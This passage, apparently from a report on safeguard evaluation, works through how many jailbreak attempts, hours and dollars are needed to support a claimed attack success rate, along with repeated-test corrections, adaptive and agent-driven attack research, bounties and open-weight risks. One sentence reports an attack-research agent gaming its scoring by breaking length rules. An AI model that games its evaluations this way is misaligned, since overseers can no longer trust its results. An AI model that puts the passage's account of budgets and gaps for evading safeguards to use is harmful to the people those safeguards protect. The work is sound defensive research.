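GovAI also sketches a preliminary framework of "safeguard levels", which would combine these results with account checks and monitoring to show which attackers a release can withstand. Recommendation 2 would help most with attack budgets, because companies now describe bypasses in different units, such as attempts, hours and dollars.

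**Developers should decide in advance when to stop testing.** A developer who stops whenever the results look good can make almost any defense pass. The plan should fix the number of attempts and hours, and which successful attacks would delay the release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends tying such thresholds to a level of risk, so that outsiders can see why a company released a model or held it back.

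Repeated testing needs a stricter rule. Suppose the true attack success rate against a defense is exactly at the limit, so the defense passes a test at 95% confidence only 5% of the time. If the developer makes ten changes that don't improve the defense and runs a new test after each, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Requiring 99.5% confidence in each of the ten tests keeps the overall chance below 5%, but each test needs about 77% more attempts.

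A developer should retest the whole system after each change, even if it only puts a new model behind an old classifier. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but a more capable model may interpret disguised requests that its predecessor could not. The developer should replay the attacks that worked before and also let testers search for new ones, because replays only test known weaknesses.

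### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to claim that each attack attempt has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires about 300,000 independent attempts with no success. At a rate limit of 10 queries per minute, one account would need 500 hours, or nearly 21 days, and twenty accounts would need about a day. The developer can lift the limit for its own testers, so these times apply mainly to outside attackers.

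This cost estimate uses the launch price of Claude Fable 5 for the attacking, target and judge models. *Behold Mythos!* gives that price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The token counts below are assumptions. The attacking model writes a new prompt for each attempt without seeing earlier replies, which keeps the attempts independent, and the judge model checks each reply.

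| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per attempt | Cost of 300,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1,000 | 500 | $0.035 | $10,500 |
| Attacker | 2,000 | 1,000 | $0.070 | $21,000 |
| Judge | 1,500 | 100 | $0.020 | $6,000 |
| Total | | | $0.125 | $37,500 |

A developer can easily afford this, and it is slightly more than the novice in Clymer's example has to spend. An attacker could spend less by using a cheaper model to write the prompts. Human testers would cost far more. The public bounty on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards produced about 100 attempts per hour, so 300,000 attempts would take about 3,000 hours and cost $300,000 at an assumed $100 per hour.

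A defense can also fail this test despite being safer than the claim requires. With a true rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than required, it would still have about a 26% chance of at least one success in 300,000 attempts. The developer could allow for one success by planning about 474,000 attempts from the start. But a single success may reveal a technique that an attacker can repeat, so someone has to read it and try it on other requests before attributing it to chance.

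Even a perfect result leaves out many attackers:

- **People who try more often.** At exactly 1 in 100,000, someone who makes 100,000 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. So does a group of 10,000 people who make ten attempts each.
- **People with one particular goal.** If the test covers 100 goals, each gets 3,000 attempts, and the limit for any single goal is only 1 in 1,000.
- **People who learn from failure.** The UK institute's adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 660,000 queries, more than twice this budget.
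- **People with another method or more access.** The result doesn't cover long conversations if every test was a single message, or anyone who has obtained the model's weights.

The 300,000 attempts should therefore be only one part of the plan. The table shows a fuller plan for a model that customers can access only through the developer's service.

| Test | Budget | What a result with no successes supports |
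|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 300,000 queries | This kind of prompt works less than once in 100,000 attempts on average |
| Adaptive automated search | 1 million queries, with full knowledge of the defense | This search fails at a budget above that of the UK institute's published attacks |
| Expert red teaming | 1,000 hours on the release version | Similar experts would find universal jailbreaks less than once per 330 hours |
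| Replays | Each earlier successful attack, at least three times | The known attacks have probably stopped working |

Ten specialists could finish the 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. Setting a limit lower than one universal jailbreak per 330 hours would take proportionally more hours. Only the first row gives a success rate per attempt, since the rule of three doesn't apply to an adaptive search.

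The independent attempts also have to differ from each other. Counting distinct replies does not always show whether they do, because a classifier that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time. The developer should also check how much the prompts vary.

### Why the same budget buys more each year

Attack methods improve, so a result at a fixed budget goes out of date. The AI agents in *Claudini* developed attack methods that beat the published ones at equal computation. On 40 weapons-related requests that the agents had not used during development, OpenAI's safeguard model withstood the best published method 52.5% of the time and the agents' best method 20%.

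The 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign did worse. The agents' best methods made it output a chosen word in 100% of 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automated tuning.

The agents had few new ideas. They made most of their progress by combining published methods and adjusting the settings, and they did far worse when they started with only GCG. Anyone willing to try enough combinations could therefore have found much of the improvement, and developers who ran published attacks with default settings had underestimated what attackers could do with the same amount of computation. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and on Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, achieved similar results, so the improvement doesn't depend on access to one particular model.

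*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should have to withstand this kind of automated research. That is reasonable for developers, who have the weights these attacks require. They would need to keep some test requests hidden from the agents. In one run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began to exploit the scoring, for example by making the attack text longer than the rules allowed. This raised its score but did not improve its attacks on unseen requests.

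The number of attempts a budget buys also changes with prices. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, released 12 weeks after Fable 5, matched or exceeded it on agentic coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. If the cost of running attacks fell at the same pace, $30,000 would buy twice as many attempts in September as in June. A developer who expects a model to stay in service for two years and attackers' effective budgets to double each year should test at four times today's budget or plan to repeat the test.

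### What can wait until after launch

A company may have only a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Clymer and colleagues don't expect testing in that period to be conclusive. In their plan, the red team continues after release, a bounty pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and the developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered ones. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access.

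This works only if the developer can respond before too much harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues use one month as an example response time, and require the developer to estimate the risk if the safeguards suddenly stopped working for that long. In the invented example above, the unprotected assistant added 1.74 successes per year, or about 0.15 per month. If that is too high, a bounty after launch can't make up for weak testing before it. The true figure could be higher, because attackers can save answers from that month and use them later.

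The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have supported bounties as a way to keep safeguards effective after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Bounties bring in far more people than a company can employ, and some will think of tasks the company's testers missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Monitoring is unlikely to catch a technique that works within a few ordinary-looking messages, so testers should look hardest for such techniques before release.

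A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with known customers and low rate limits, and widen access as the evidence grows. If 1,000 expert hours before launch and 2,000 hours of bounty work afterward produce no universal jailbreak, the upper limit on the discovery rate, by the rule of three, falls from one per 330 hours to one per 1,000. The hours can be combined only if the safeguards stay the same and the bounty participants are as skilled as the experts.

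Developers can't wait for evidence from real use when an attack could do irreversible damage. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, considered a challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He accepted that newer models are much harder to attack, but still advised against using them where a prompt injection could do such damage. A company can correct a wrong calendar entry after the first report, but it may not be able to recover a payment or a leaked medical record. Developers should require a person to approve actions that could cause this kind of harm, or remove the agent's ability to take them.

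Developers who publish a model's weights can't rely on later fixes. They can release a safer version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep it, attack it without rate limits and retrain it. The budget for testing an open model before release therefore has to cover fine-tuning as well as prompts, and allow for attackers who may still be working on the model years later.
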